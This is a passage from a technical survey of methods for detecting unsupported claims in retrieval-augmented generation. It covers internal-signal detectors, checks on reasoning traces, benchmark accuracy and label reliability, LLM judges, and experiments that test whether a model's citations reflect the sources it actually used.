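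The parametric knowledge score, *P*, measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's prediction of the next token. Researchers believe these networks, which are part of each layer, store much of what a model has learned. The program applies the logit lens, which converts a vector from any layer into probabilities for the next token, just before and just after the network. *P* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero if they are identical.

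ReDeEP then combines the scores for each token *t*:

*H*(*t*) = α × (sum of *P* over selected layers) − β × (sum of *E* over selected heads)

A regression on labelled examples sets the positive weights α and β. The selected layers are late layers whose *P* scores correlate strongly with hallucination, and the selected heads are those that tend to copy information from the context. The score for the whole answer is the average of *H* over its tokens.

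In an invented example with one layer, one head and both weights set to 1, a date that the model supplies from memory might have a *P* of 0.6 and an *E* of 0.3, so *H* is 0.3. A date that it copies from a passage might have a *P* of 0.1 and an *E* of 0.8, so *H* is −0.7. The first date is more suspicious because its *H* is higher. A second version of ReDeEP saves computation by scoring chunks of text. It uses attention to match each chunk of the answer to a chunk of evidence, then uses an embedding model to measure how similar they are.

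In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher average external context scores for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. Sun and colleagues also added noise to the copying heads' attention and amplified the selected feed-forward networks. These changes reduced the probability of truthful answers more than similar changes to other parts of the model did. The scores therefore seem to reflect components that affect truthfulness, at least in this model. But each new model, and often each new dataset, requires a new selection of heads and layers.

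*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) runs the model over the answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once with random ones, and compares the model's predictions for each token. If the predictions barely differ, the retrieved documents had little influence, so the comparison is close to a direct measure of sensitivity to the evidence. Changes between tokens with similar vectors count for less, so a change from "car" to "vehicle" counts for less than one from "car" to "tree". Years such as 1934 and 1938 may also have similar vectors, in which case LUMINA would underestimate how much a passage changed a predicted date.

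LUMINA's second signal is how late in the network the model settles on its prediction. A late decision supposedly means that the model has added more of its own knowledge. If *I* is this signal and *E* is now the influence of the documents, the score for a token is

*H* = λ × *I* − (1 − λ) × *E*

with λ normally set to 0.5. Again, the program averages the scores over the answer. Yeh and colleagues tested their interpretation by removing the documents, which should force a model to use more of its own knowledge. As predicted, *I* increased in all four models. But a model might also settle late because it is working something out from the passages. Apart from errors caused by bad labels or poor documents, LUMINA's mistakes tended to come when the two signals were close and the task needed more reasoning.

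The two runs together took less than a second for a response of about 150 tokens on an Nvidia H100, an AI processor. But averaging is a weakness, because one contradiction has little effect on the score of an otherwise faithful answer. When GPT-5 classified a sample of 50 hallucinated responses that LUMINA had missed, it attributed 64% of them to this problem in summaries.

*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's internal vectors instead of its predictions. An open model processes the finished answer with and without the retrieved documents, and CORTEX subtracts one vector from the other for each token. A small classifier, trained on labelled tokens, uses the difference to estimate whether the token is unsupported. The open model doesn't have to be the one that wrote the answer, so CORTEX, like LUMINA, can check answers from commercial models whose internals are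 inaccessible.

CORTEX includes a correction that is particularly relevant to reasoning traces. Once a trace contains the dates 1936 and 1934, the words "1934 is earlier" follow from the trace itself. Removing the passages would barely change the vectors for those words, so they could look unsupported. Furumai and colleagues therefore calculate a second quantity:

*c*ᵢ = Δ*h*ᵢ − Σ αᵢⱼ Δ*h*ⱼ

Here Δ*h*ᵢ is the difference for the current token, and the sum is over the earlier tokens *j*, weighted by the current token's attention to each. The result, *c*ᵢ, is what remains after subtracting the influence that reached the token through earlier parts of the answer. The classifier receives both Δ*h*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ. A final step smooths the scores so that flagged tokens form continuous phrases, as they do in human annotations. Training CORTEX requires detailed labels, which are scarce, and its results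 may depend on how well the open model understands the text.

A passage can influence an answer without supporting it. In the bridge trace with the mapping error, the model takes the rail date, 1931, from the passage and uses it as the road date. ReDeEP would probably give that token a low score because the model copied it from the evidence. Conversely, if a model recalls from memory a date that the passage also contains, these detectors may flag the text even though it is evidence-faithful. When a second model reads the text, its activity can't show how the first model reached its answer.

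### The faulty bridge traces, step by step

The table applies claim-by-claim checking to the five faulty traces about the bridges, using the labels that a perfect checker would assign given both passages. The last column is for a separate check, in which the checker ignores the passages and judges whether the conclusion follows if the earlier steps are assumed true.

| Fault in the trace | Earlier steps against the passages | Conclusion against the passages | Conclusion against the earlier steps |
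|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses the Corrow passage as irrelevant | Dismissal is wrong; 1936 is entailed | Contradicted | Does not follow |
| Uses the rail date for the Arlen Bridge | Both entailed | Contradicted | Follows if "opened" means "to road traffic" |
| Compares 1936 and 1934 incorrectly | Both entailed | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Right answer, but claims the Arlen Bridge never carried cars | The claim about cars is contradicted; 1934 is entailed | Entailed | Follows |
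| Right answer, but omits the Arlen Bridge's road date | Both entailed | Entailed | Does not follow |

A detector that checks only the final answer would flag the first three traces and pass the other two. Checking each step catches the fourth trace, which reaches the right answer for a wrong reason. Splitting the steps into claims also helps, because the faulty step contains two. "The Arlen Bridge is a railway bridge" could pass, since the bridge did open to rail, but "it has never carried cars" contradicts the passage.

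Only the check against the earlier steps catches the fifth trace. It also helps to distinguish the second and third traces, which have the same labels in the two middle columns. The third trace's conclusion contradicts the model's own premises, but the reasoning in the second is sound if "opened" means "opened to road traffic", so the fault there must be in how the model read the passage.

The first trace is hard to check for a different reason. "The passage on the Corrow Bridge does not help" is a claim about the evidence rather than the bridge, and no sentence in the passages supports or contradicts it. A checker needs the question to recognise that the passage is relevant. It then has to establish that the supposedly missing information is there, as the database method did with the cost of the second floor.

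### When the text is a reasoning trace

The steps of a trace depend on one another, but many detectors check each sentence on its own. A detector cannot check "So it was earlier" without knowing what "it" refers to. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite sentences so that they could stand alone. This changed 57% of the claims in one set of long answers, but only 11% of those in REVEAL, the dataset of reasoning chains. They found that the rewriting did not improve MiniCheck's average results, but they still expect it to be necessary in general.

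A checker also needs to determine what to compare each step with. Jacovi and colleagues left that choice to their annotators, who sorted the steps into attribution steps and logical steps. An automatic checker would have to sort the steps itself, and if it misclassified a logical step as an attribution step, it could reject a valid inference because no passage contains it. An early error can also affect many later steps. If a model misreads a date and then reasons correctly from it, a checker that compares every step with the passages may report five errors when only the date needs correcting.

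Models often try out ideas in a trace and then drop them. In an invented example, a model writes, "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1931, so it carried road traffic first. Wait, that is the rail date. Cars started using it in 1936, and the Corrow Bridge opened to them in 1934. So the Corrow Bridge was first." This is good reasoning, and the second sentence corrects the only mistake. But RT4CHART splits each sentence separately, so it would extract the claim that the Arlen Bridge carried road traffic first without the correction. The passages contradict that claim, and one contradicted claim is enough to flag the whole text.

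A checker for reasoning traces should identify which claims the model still relies on when it reaches its answer. This fits the working definition of misalignment, which counts only steps that matter to the answer. Ignoring everything before a word like "wait" would be too crude, since a model can correct a date and still keep a conclusion it drew from the wrong date.

Detection is also harder when the evidence and the trace are long. RT4CHART's default settings split 100 sentences of evidence into six windows, so a trace with 40 claims would need 240 checks in the first round and 40 in the second. Methods that average over the whole text need less computation, but each error lowers the score less as the trace gets longer. If one of those 40 claims is wrong, a RAGAS-style score is still 0.975.

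Traces also contain more background knowledge than answers, because the model writes out facts that an answer would leave unstated. The answer to the question about which character cannot eat Brandade is just a name, but the trace includes the step "Brandade contains fish". RT4CHART would label this step baseless, and RAGTruth's annotators would mark it as a hallucination that may be true. A checker for traces needs something like FaithJudge's "benign" label for such steps, and a reliable way to confirm that they are correct. Looking them up in a reference work is slower but safer than relying on a judge's parametric knowledge, which may contain the same mistake as the trace.

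## How accurate are the detectors?

A detector's accuracy depends heavily on the test. *MuninAI* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.950 for MiniCheck, the small model that checks one sentence at a time, on answers to questions from RAGTruth. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen faulty answer as more likely to be faulty than a randomly chosen faultless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. But on difficult summaries in *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), the same version of MiniCheck reached a balanced accuracy of 50.5%, no better than guessing.

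Most other scores combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty answers that the detector flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

### What the test sets contain

In RAGTruth, the mistakes arose naturally, but the models that made them date from 2023, and the source texts are short, averaging 381 words. Across all six models, 43.1% of responses had at least one marked mistake. The rate for GPT-4's answers to questions was about 5%, so most of the mistakes come from much weaker models.

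RAGTruth's original annotators also missed many faults. In 2025, Blue Guardrails released RAGTruth++, a re-annotation of 408 of the test responses that raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues, who developed the claim-checking method RT4CHART, then revised the labels for 2,675 responses and called the result RAGTruth-Enhance. They used a language model to pick out 1,546 responses where it disagreed with the original labels, and two team members reviewed each one. The reviewers found at least one fault in 676 of these responses where the original annotators had marked none. In one example, a news report stated that an illness had affected 100 people, 95 passengers and five crew, but the response contained "100 passengers and 5 crew". Yu and colleagues left the remaining labels unchanged after checking a sample of 70, so any faults that both the annotators and the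 language model missed are probably still unmarked.

FaithBench has 660 summaries of 66 passages, written by ten models from 2024. Bao and colleagues chose passages whose summaries five popular detectors had often labelled differently, which pushes those detectors' scores towards 50%. When two detectors disagree about whether a summary is faulty, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on such cases is 50% however accurate they are on other summaries. The five detectors had an average balanced accuracy of 51.5%. The cases do seem to be hard in general, since three versions of MiniCheck, which were not used in the selection, scored only 50.5% to 55.0%.

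Bao and colleagues warn that their FaithBench results may not hold for ordinary summaries. The benchmark is more useful for testing whether a new detector can handle cases on which older detectors disagreed. FaithJudge scored 84.0% on a version of FaithBench.

TRIVIA+, which Chen and colleagues released in May 2026, tests detectors on longer evidence. It contains 3,224 answers from three models, with source texts that average 9,300 characters and run to 94,000. The longest source text for a question in RAGTruth has about 2,800 characters. To find enough faults, Chen and colleagues selected questions where one model's answer shared almost no words with the reference answer, so the share of faulty answers, 35%, is higher than it would be in an unselected sample.

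All of these test sets consist of finished answers, summaries and descriptions. None of them measures how well a detector checks a reasoning trace.

### Why planted errors can mislead

Many other test sets use planted errors, which researchers insert into a correct text or ask a model to write. Natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to annotate (*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, 2026), whereas someone who plants an error already knows where it is. But in *Mycelium*, a review of detection benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov (2026) caution that success on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones.

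HaluEval, a widely used test set of this kind, contains wrong answers that GPT-3.5 wrote on request. Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral 7B, as a detector on each of three test sets in turn. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, but only 0.671 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. When they plotted the answers by similarity, HaluEval's wrong answers were separate from the correct ones, while natural errors were mixed in with correct answers. A detector could therefore do well on HaluEval by recognising how GPT-3.5 writes when asked for a wrong answer, without comparing the answer with the evidence.

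F1 can exaggerate the difference, because half of HaluEval's answers are faulty, and precision rises when faults are more common. AUROC doesn't have this problem:

| Detector | HaluEval (planted) | RAGTruth questions (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trained on each set | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.906 | 0.586 | 0.795 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |

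SelfCheckGPT generates several alternative answers and checks whether they agree with the one being tested. It easily beats a plain LLM judge on HaluEval's planted errors, but on RAGTruth it is close to guessing and far behind the judge. The judge distinguished faulty answers from sound ones equally well on both datasets, but its F1 fell from 0.825 on HaluEval to 0.617 on RAGTruth, almost entirely because a smaller share of RAGTruth's answers are faulty. Testing on planted errors therefore overstates the accuracy of some detectors much more than others, and can rank them in the wrong order.

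A detector that reads a model's internal activity shows a similar gap. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026), it scored about 1.0 on HaluEval and 0.83 on RAGTruth by the same measure.

### Near-perfect precision with most errors missed

Yu and colleagues compared RT4CHART with four other detectors on both re-annotated versions of RAGTruth. They ran RT4CHART with two different language models:

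| Detector | RAGTruth++ precision | RAGTruth++ recall | RAGTruth-Enhance precision | RAGTruth-Enhance recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 0.808 | 0.983 | 0.663 | 0.992 |
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.781 | 0.920 |
| Vectara's commercial HHEM | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.894 | 0.608 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.921 | 0.233 | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| MetaQA | 0.941 | 0.216 | 0.853 | 0.102 |
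| SelfCheckGPT | 0.843 | 0.143 | 1.000 | 0.167 |

On RAGTruth++, every answer that HHEM flagged was faulty, but it missed 73% of the faulty answers. Its precision was still 100%, because precision measures only the share of flagged answers that are faulty. A detector gets results like this when it flags only the most obvious cases. Because HHEM gives the whole answer a single score, a long answer with one wrong number may still pass. Raising the threshold would catch more faults but also cause more false alarms.

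High precision is also easier to achieve when most responses are faulty, because a detector has few faultless ones to flag by mistake. RAGTruth++ averages more than two marked spans per response, so its share of faulty responses is probably high.

LettuceDetect's low recall may also come from training on RAGTruth's original labels, which counted many faulty passages as acceptable.

LLM judges tend to make the opposite mistake, flagging sound answers as faulty. Vukovic and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the answers to RAGTruth's questions directly. It caught 97.5% of the faulty answers (recall), but only 30.1% of the answers it flagged were faulty (precision). Their method of checking answers against a database raised precision to 42.8% and lowered recall to 92.5%. They used RAGTruth's original labels, so some of the false alarms may be real faults that the annotators missed.

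### Longer evidence

ReDeEP, which compares a model's use of the context with its use of stored knowledge, did worse on TRIVIA+ than on RAGTruth. When Chen and colleagues ran it with two versions of Llama 2, its F1 fell from 0.630 to 0.535 with the 7-billion-parameter version and from 0.612 to 0.531 with the 13-billion-parameter version. The TRIVIA+ scores are only slightly better than the F1 of about 0.52 that a detector would get by flagging every answer, since 35% of the answers in TRIVIA+ are faulty.

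ReDeEP also has to store the attention between every pair of tokens. This exceeded the memory of a 95-gigabyte graphics processor for 14% of the test answers with the smaller model and 22% with the larger one. Chen and colleagues gave those answers a neutral score of 0.5, which accounts for some of the fall.

The six other detectors tested on TRIVIA+ all did worse on source texts longer than 5,000 characters than on those under 1,000. F1 fell by 0.09 for the plain LLM judge, 0.22 for the trained Mistral model and 0.23 for SelfCheckGPT with Claude. But the share of faulty answers was also lower for the long texts, at 27.8% compared with 40.0% for the short ones. If the judge's recall and false-alarm rate were the same at every length, that difference alone would lower its F1 by about 0.09, so it could explain the judge's entire loss. The Mistral model lost more than twice as much, so length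 probably did make its task harder. Chen and colleagues had left the longest 16% of examples out of its training data, which may have contributed.

### What a flag means when faults are rare

The share of faulty answers matters even more in everyday use. Suppose that a system gives 1,000 answers and 50 of them (5%) are faulty. A detector with 80% recall catches 40 of these. If it also flags 10% of the 950 faultless answers, it raises 95 false alarms. Only 40 of its 135 flags are right, or about 30%. In general, if *p* is the share of faulty answers, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

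precision = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The next table shows how the same detector performs at three different shares of faulty answers. The highest share is from RAGTruth. The lowest is from *HalluPeer* (2026), in which two experts read 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers and found 20 hallucinations.

| Share of faulty answers | Faults caught per 1,000 answers | False alarms per 1,000 answers | Flags that are right |
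|---|---|---|---|
| 43.1% | 345 | 57 | 86% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1.7% | 14 | 98 | 12% |

A detector can therefore look reliable on a benchmark and still be wrong about most of what it flags in use. It may still be worth using. At a 5% fault rate, a person who reviews the 135 answers flagged out of 1,000 finds 80% of the faults, and only about 1% of the unflagged answers are faulty. But if the system automatically withholds or rewrites every flagged answer, it interferes with 95 good answers to catch 40 faulty ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would make about 81% of the flags correct.

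False alarms also accumulate in long reasoning traces. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 1% of supported claims and rejects a trace if it flags any claim. If the false alarms are independent, it will reject about a third of faultless traces with 40 claims. At a 5% false-alarm rate per claim, it will reject 87% of them.

### How reliable are the human labels?

All these scores measure agreement with the human labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector will score only 90%, while one that makes the same mistakes as the annotators will score higher.

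The annotators of TRIVIA+ had two rounds of training, with feedback from the researchers. Individually they were right about 77% of the time, and when two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.46. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six labels for each sentence.

Many of the FaithBench annotators specialized in hallucination detection, yet their agreement before they discussed their labels was sometimes no better than chance. After discussion, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.75 for clearly faultless and clearly faulty summaries. It fell to 0.58 when they also had to decide which cases were questionable.

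Agreement between annotators does not guarantee that their labels are right, because two people who skim the same long answer can easily miss the same wrong number. RAGTruth's annotators agreed on most responses but missed most of the hallucinated spans that RAGTruth++ later marked.

In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suggest another reason for missed faults. A summary is supposed to count as faithful only if the source supports every sentence, but annotators who give one label to the whole summary may approve it if most of the sentences are right. They used five small language models as judges and found that 2% to 40% of the summaries people had labelled faithful, depending on the dataset, contained a sentence that all five judges rejected. They then checked 78 of the rejected sentences by hand and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. The sample is small, but it shows that a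 strict detector can be scored as wrong when it correctly rejects a summary.

Labels for exact spans are even less consistent. Belikova and Rykov used a dataset in which several people had marked errors in the same texts, and compared each person's spans with those most of the others chose. The average F1 was 0.65 when they counted overlapping characters and 0.29 when the spans had to match exactly. A detector as consistent as one of these annotators would score about 0.65 for overlap. RT4CHART scored 0.40 on RAGTruth++ and 0.48 on RAGTruth-Enhance. These scores are only roughly comparable with the annotators' because the texts differ, but the annotators' disagreement suggests that the realistic maximum is well below 1.

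Replacing human annotators with a language model can make a judge look much better than it is. When Chen and colleagues scored a judge against labels from an LLM, its F1 was 0.929, but against human labels for the same answers it was 0.692. The first score was inflated because the judge and the LLM labels shared many of the same mistakes.

### Frontier models as judges

The strongest results from 2026 come from large general-purpose models. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) compared five judge configurations with human ratings. People rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully each text expressed a short list of facts as sentences, a simpler task than answering from retrieved passages. The table covers 108 texts that were not used to tune the judges' prompt. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large differences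 more than small ones.

| Judge | Weighted kappa | Same rating as the human |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.755 | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.750 | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.739 | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.711 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.350 | 48.1% |

Four of the five detectors scored too close together to tell apart on a sample this small. More reasoning did not clearly help GPT-5.6 Sol, since it improved agreement on the larger tuning sample but not on this one.

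The choice of judge also affected the study's findings about the models that wrote the texts. When the input contradicted real-world facts, their faithfulness scores were 0.049 points lower on the five-point scale with Kimi K3 as judge, and 0.177 points lower with DeepSeek grading the same texts. A study using only DeepSeek would have reported a much stronger conflict between input and parametric knowledge. Kochelka and colleagues stress that overall agreement with people would not have revealed this bias, because DeepSeek's ratings were within one point of the human ratings for 80.9% of the tuning sample.

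Results for RAG answers are less complete. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored 50 answers for faithfulness, and their scores correlated at 0.96. GPT-5.1's scores correlated with theirs at more than 0.77. But scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the same 80 answers quite differently, with a Kendall's tau of 0.38, where 1 means identical rankings.

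*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports higher agreement on a simpler task, deciding whether a source supports a single claim. Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts matched one annotator's on 95.0% of 101 claims, and GPT-5.2's matched on 94.1%. Gemini flagged all 46 claims the annotator considered unsupported and wrongly flagged five others, so 90% of its flags were correct. The researchers had chosen the claims so that Gemini's own verdicts were evenly split. This can inflate recall, though not precision, because claims that Gemini approves may be much more common in practice. With only 50 approved claims in the sample, a small share of missed faults could easily have gone unnoticed.

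A second annotator labelled 102 different claims, and agreement fell to 90.2% for Gemini and 82.4% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that this annotator accepted, mostly borderline cases where it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly.

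## Does a correct citation show that the model used the source?

Even a perfect detector of unsupported claims could confirm only that a passage supports a sentence, not that the model got the sentence from that passage. Readers tend to assume both. If a model cites a hospital's protocol for a dose, for example, the dose appears to come from the protocol. But if the model recalled the dose from training, it may give the same one after the hospital changes the protocol.

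### Support and reliance

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage also had a causal influence on the claim. A faithful citation therefore meets a stricter standard than an "evidence-faithful" claim, which requires only support. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) made a similar distinction, but its "contributive" sources were a model's training data, not retrieved passages.

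Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a passage that states this. The citation is correct, but it is faithful only if the model took the answer from the passage. If the model recalled the answer and then found a passage that agreed, the citation is post-rationalized, although the text looks the same. Post-rationalization can also produce an incorrect citation, for example to a passage that mentions Berlin but only describes its nightlife.

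Some systems write the whole answer first and search for sources afterwards, so their citations cannot be faithful. When a model writes its citations along with the answer, it takes an experiment to find out whether they are faithful.

### The planting probe

By this definition, irrelevant text should not change a faithful citation as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues turned this into a test:

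1. The model answers a question from a few retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The experimenter copies a few words from a cited statement and adds them to a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its input.
4. The experimenter checks whether the model now cites the altered passage for that statement.

Researchers asked Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG, who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. It correctly answered Carl Weathers and cited two passages. The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer but now cited the Nixon passage as well.

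The published version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), reports that the model cited the altered passage in 116 of 936 cases (12%) when the passage was random, 273 of 476 (57%) when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 290 of 525 (55%) when the model had cited it for something else.

The figure of "up to 57%" is therefore the highest of three rates, all measured on deliberately altered inputs, so it does not mean that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues also discarded the 30% to 37% of cases where the original statement was missing from the new answer. If those cases had been kept and none had counted as a hit, the 57% would fall to 39%. Command R+ cited three of its five passages for a typical statement, so it could add the altered passage without dropping the original ones.

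### A reproduction with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the probe on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5 7B. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to choose between the original passage and the altered one.

In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of an episode of a Batman television series. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article was still in its input.

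A citation can also change when nobody has planted anything. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, had GPT-5.4 answer repeatedly from identical inputs, and 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a given source changed. Khan and Bhuyan removed this randomness by having the model always choose the most probable next token. They also added a control, in which the model answers from the same passages without the planted words, and subtracted its rate:

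attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main version of the test, the words were inserted into a passage that the model had not cited. Removing them restores the original input exactly, so the model repeats its original answer and the control rate is zero. The attributable rate was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets use Wikipedia passages. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, but the experiment cannot show which difference explains its low rate.

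The control matters more when the words go into a passage that the model has already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan selected passages that the model had cited, so if any citation of the passage counts, the rate is 100% even without the planted words. The raw rate of 79% to 90% with the planted words is therefore an artefact of that selection, not evidence of widespread post-rationalization. When they counted only citations for the sentence that supplied the words, the attributable rate was 10.6% to 19.7%, and only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. The 55% for Command R+ comes from a similar version of the test, but Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the specific statement, so this artefact probably does not explain it.

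### Training for correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, which are models trained to run their own searches while they reason. All three started as Qwen2.5 7B and learned mainly from outcome rewards, although R-Search also received rewards for steps in its search. For this test, the agents could not search and had to use the same five passages as the base model. The table shows the percentage of claims for which each model cited the altered passage:

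| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents did detectably better than the base model. R-Search did worse on all four datasets, but only the three-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since an outcome reward doesn't depend on which passage the model cites.

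The design had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about seven points. That is half the base model's rate on Natural Questions, so a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed there. On RAGTruth, the base rate was only 2.9%, so a seven-point improvement was impossible. The best evidence against a large benefit comes from HAGRID, where the 95% confidence intervals rule out a reduction of more than about five points for every agent.

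The agents were also using an unfamiliar format. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the two rates cover partly different questions. An agent might also cite more faithfully when it chooses its own searches. The VERITAS project has studied the separate question of whether an agent's reasoning trace matches those searches.

### What a moved citation shows

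When the citation moves to the Batman plot summary, matching words have evidently influenced the model's choice of source. This does not prove that the model ignored the article about Ledger when it wrote the answer. It could have taken the name from the article and then chosen a citation by matching words. With unaltered passages, this would often lead to the right source, because the answer's words came from there. Conversely, a citation that stays in place may belong to an answer the model recalled from memory. The probe therefore gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of cited passages a model did not use.

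Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading, that citing the altered passage could count as following instructions, since they had told the model to answer only from the passages and the planted words are in that passage. The Ledger case can be read this way because the plot summary already mentions Batman and the Joker, and it nearly contains the claim once "Heath Ledger plays the" is added at the end.

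The charitable reading is harder to accept when the passage is unrelated to the question. With passages taken from other questions, the attributable rate was 10.8% on Natural Questions, 4.4% on QAMPARI, 7.6% on HAGRID and 2.1% on RAGTruth. Compared with the main test, these rates are about a quarter lower on Natural Questions and RAGTruth, and about half as high on QAMPARI and HAGRID. Khan and Bhuyan did not check the flagged cases by hand, so it is unclear how often each reading applies.

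van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, provide evidence from inside a model that citing and answering are partly separate. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a question with either a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", or an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activity from one run into the other and measured how much more likely the model became to start a citation.

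The word "Uganda" in the question is the same in both runs, but swapping the model's activity at that word was enough to restore or disrupt the citation. The model seems to detect that the question and the document mention the same country. The model's representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences on the citation. Amplifying the components involved restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely changed answer accuracy.

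Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may choose its citations in parallel with its answer. But they did not trace how the model produces the answer, so the two processes may overlap.

### Removing the cited passage

A more direct way to test reliance is to remove the cited text and measure how likely the model is to write the same statement. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use two scores. If *r* is the statement, *C* is all the text supplied and *E* is the cited part, then

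probability drop = log *p*(*r* | *C*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*)

probability hold = log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C*)

A large drop means the model needed the cited text. A hold near or above zero means the cited text was enough without the rest. For example, a model might give the statement a probability of 0.6 with all the text, 0.06 without the cited part and 0.5 with only the cited part. With natural logarithms, the drop is 2.3 and the hold is −0.18, so the model relied heavily on the cited text and needed little else. If the model also knew the fact from training, the probability without the cited part might be 0.5, and the drop would be only 0.18.

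A small drop can therefore mean that the model did not need the passage, a point made in *ContextCite* (2024), which presents another removal method. But the drop will also be small if a second passage contains the same fact, even if the model took that fact from the passage it cited. Removal measures whether the model could have answered without the passage, which is not quite the same as whether the model used it.

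A large effect from removing a passage can also be misleading. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) removed passages one at a time for a question about whether two film directors had the same nationality. One of the cited passages had little influence, while seven uncited ones changed the output. But their score counts changes in wording, and their threshold labels about half of the passages influential by design. The result also comes from a single example.

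### Altering the cited passage

Changing a fact in the passage, as in the experiments on parametric override, avoids some of this ambiguity. Wallat and colleagues proposed such a test but left it to future work because they thought it would require a better understanding of the model's internal processes. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used a simpler version that relies only on what the model writes. They found a date or number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the new value, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had answered from memory.

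For example, when a date in passages about the Seljuk Empire was changed to 1866, Qwen2.5 7B still wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of the altered passages. For the first iPhone, it followed the altered passages and gave the year as 1967.

Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory, with Qwen2.5 7B at 8.2% and Llama 3.1 8B the highest at 15.7%. In the four models with at least three billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about where a claim came from by seeing that it has a citation.

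The rates depend on how the passages are altered. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles, where the model could still read the true value. Correcting this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5 7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The same model repeated the original value 4.6% of the time when the false date was two to five years off, but 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. The test therefore partly measures whether a model rejects implausible dates. Doing so is often sensible, so the figures for small changes are a better guide to how much the model relies on the passages.

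Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment models could not distinguish claims based on memory from claims based on the passages. This mainly shows that these small models fail to detect a changed number. The original value was no longer in any passage, so the claims from memory conflicted with the text that the models checked, and a competent checker should have detected the conflict. Abbas and colleagues call the failure structural, because a model that answers from memory tends to cite a passage that agrees with it. That is a good argument about ordinary passages, where a citation will pass a check for support whether or not the model used the source, but it does not explain why the checkers missed claims that conflicted with the passages.

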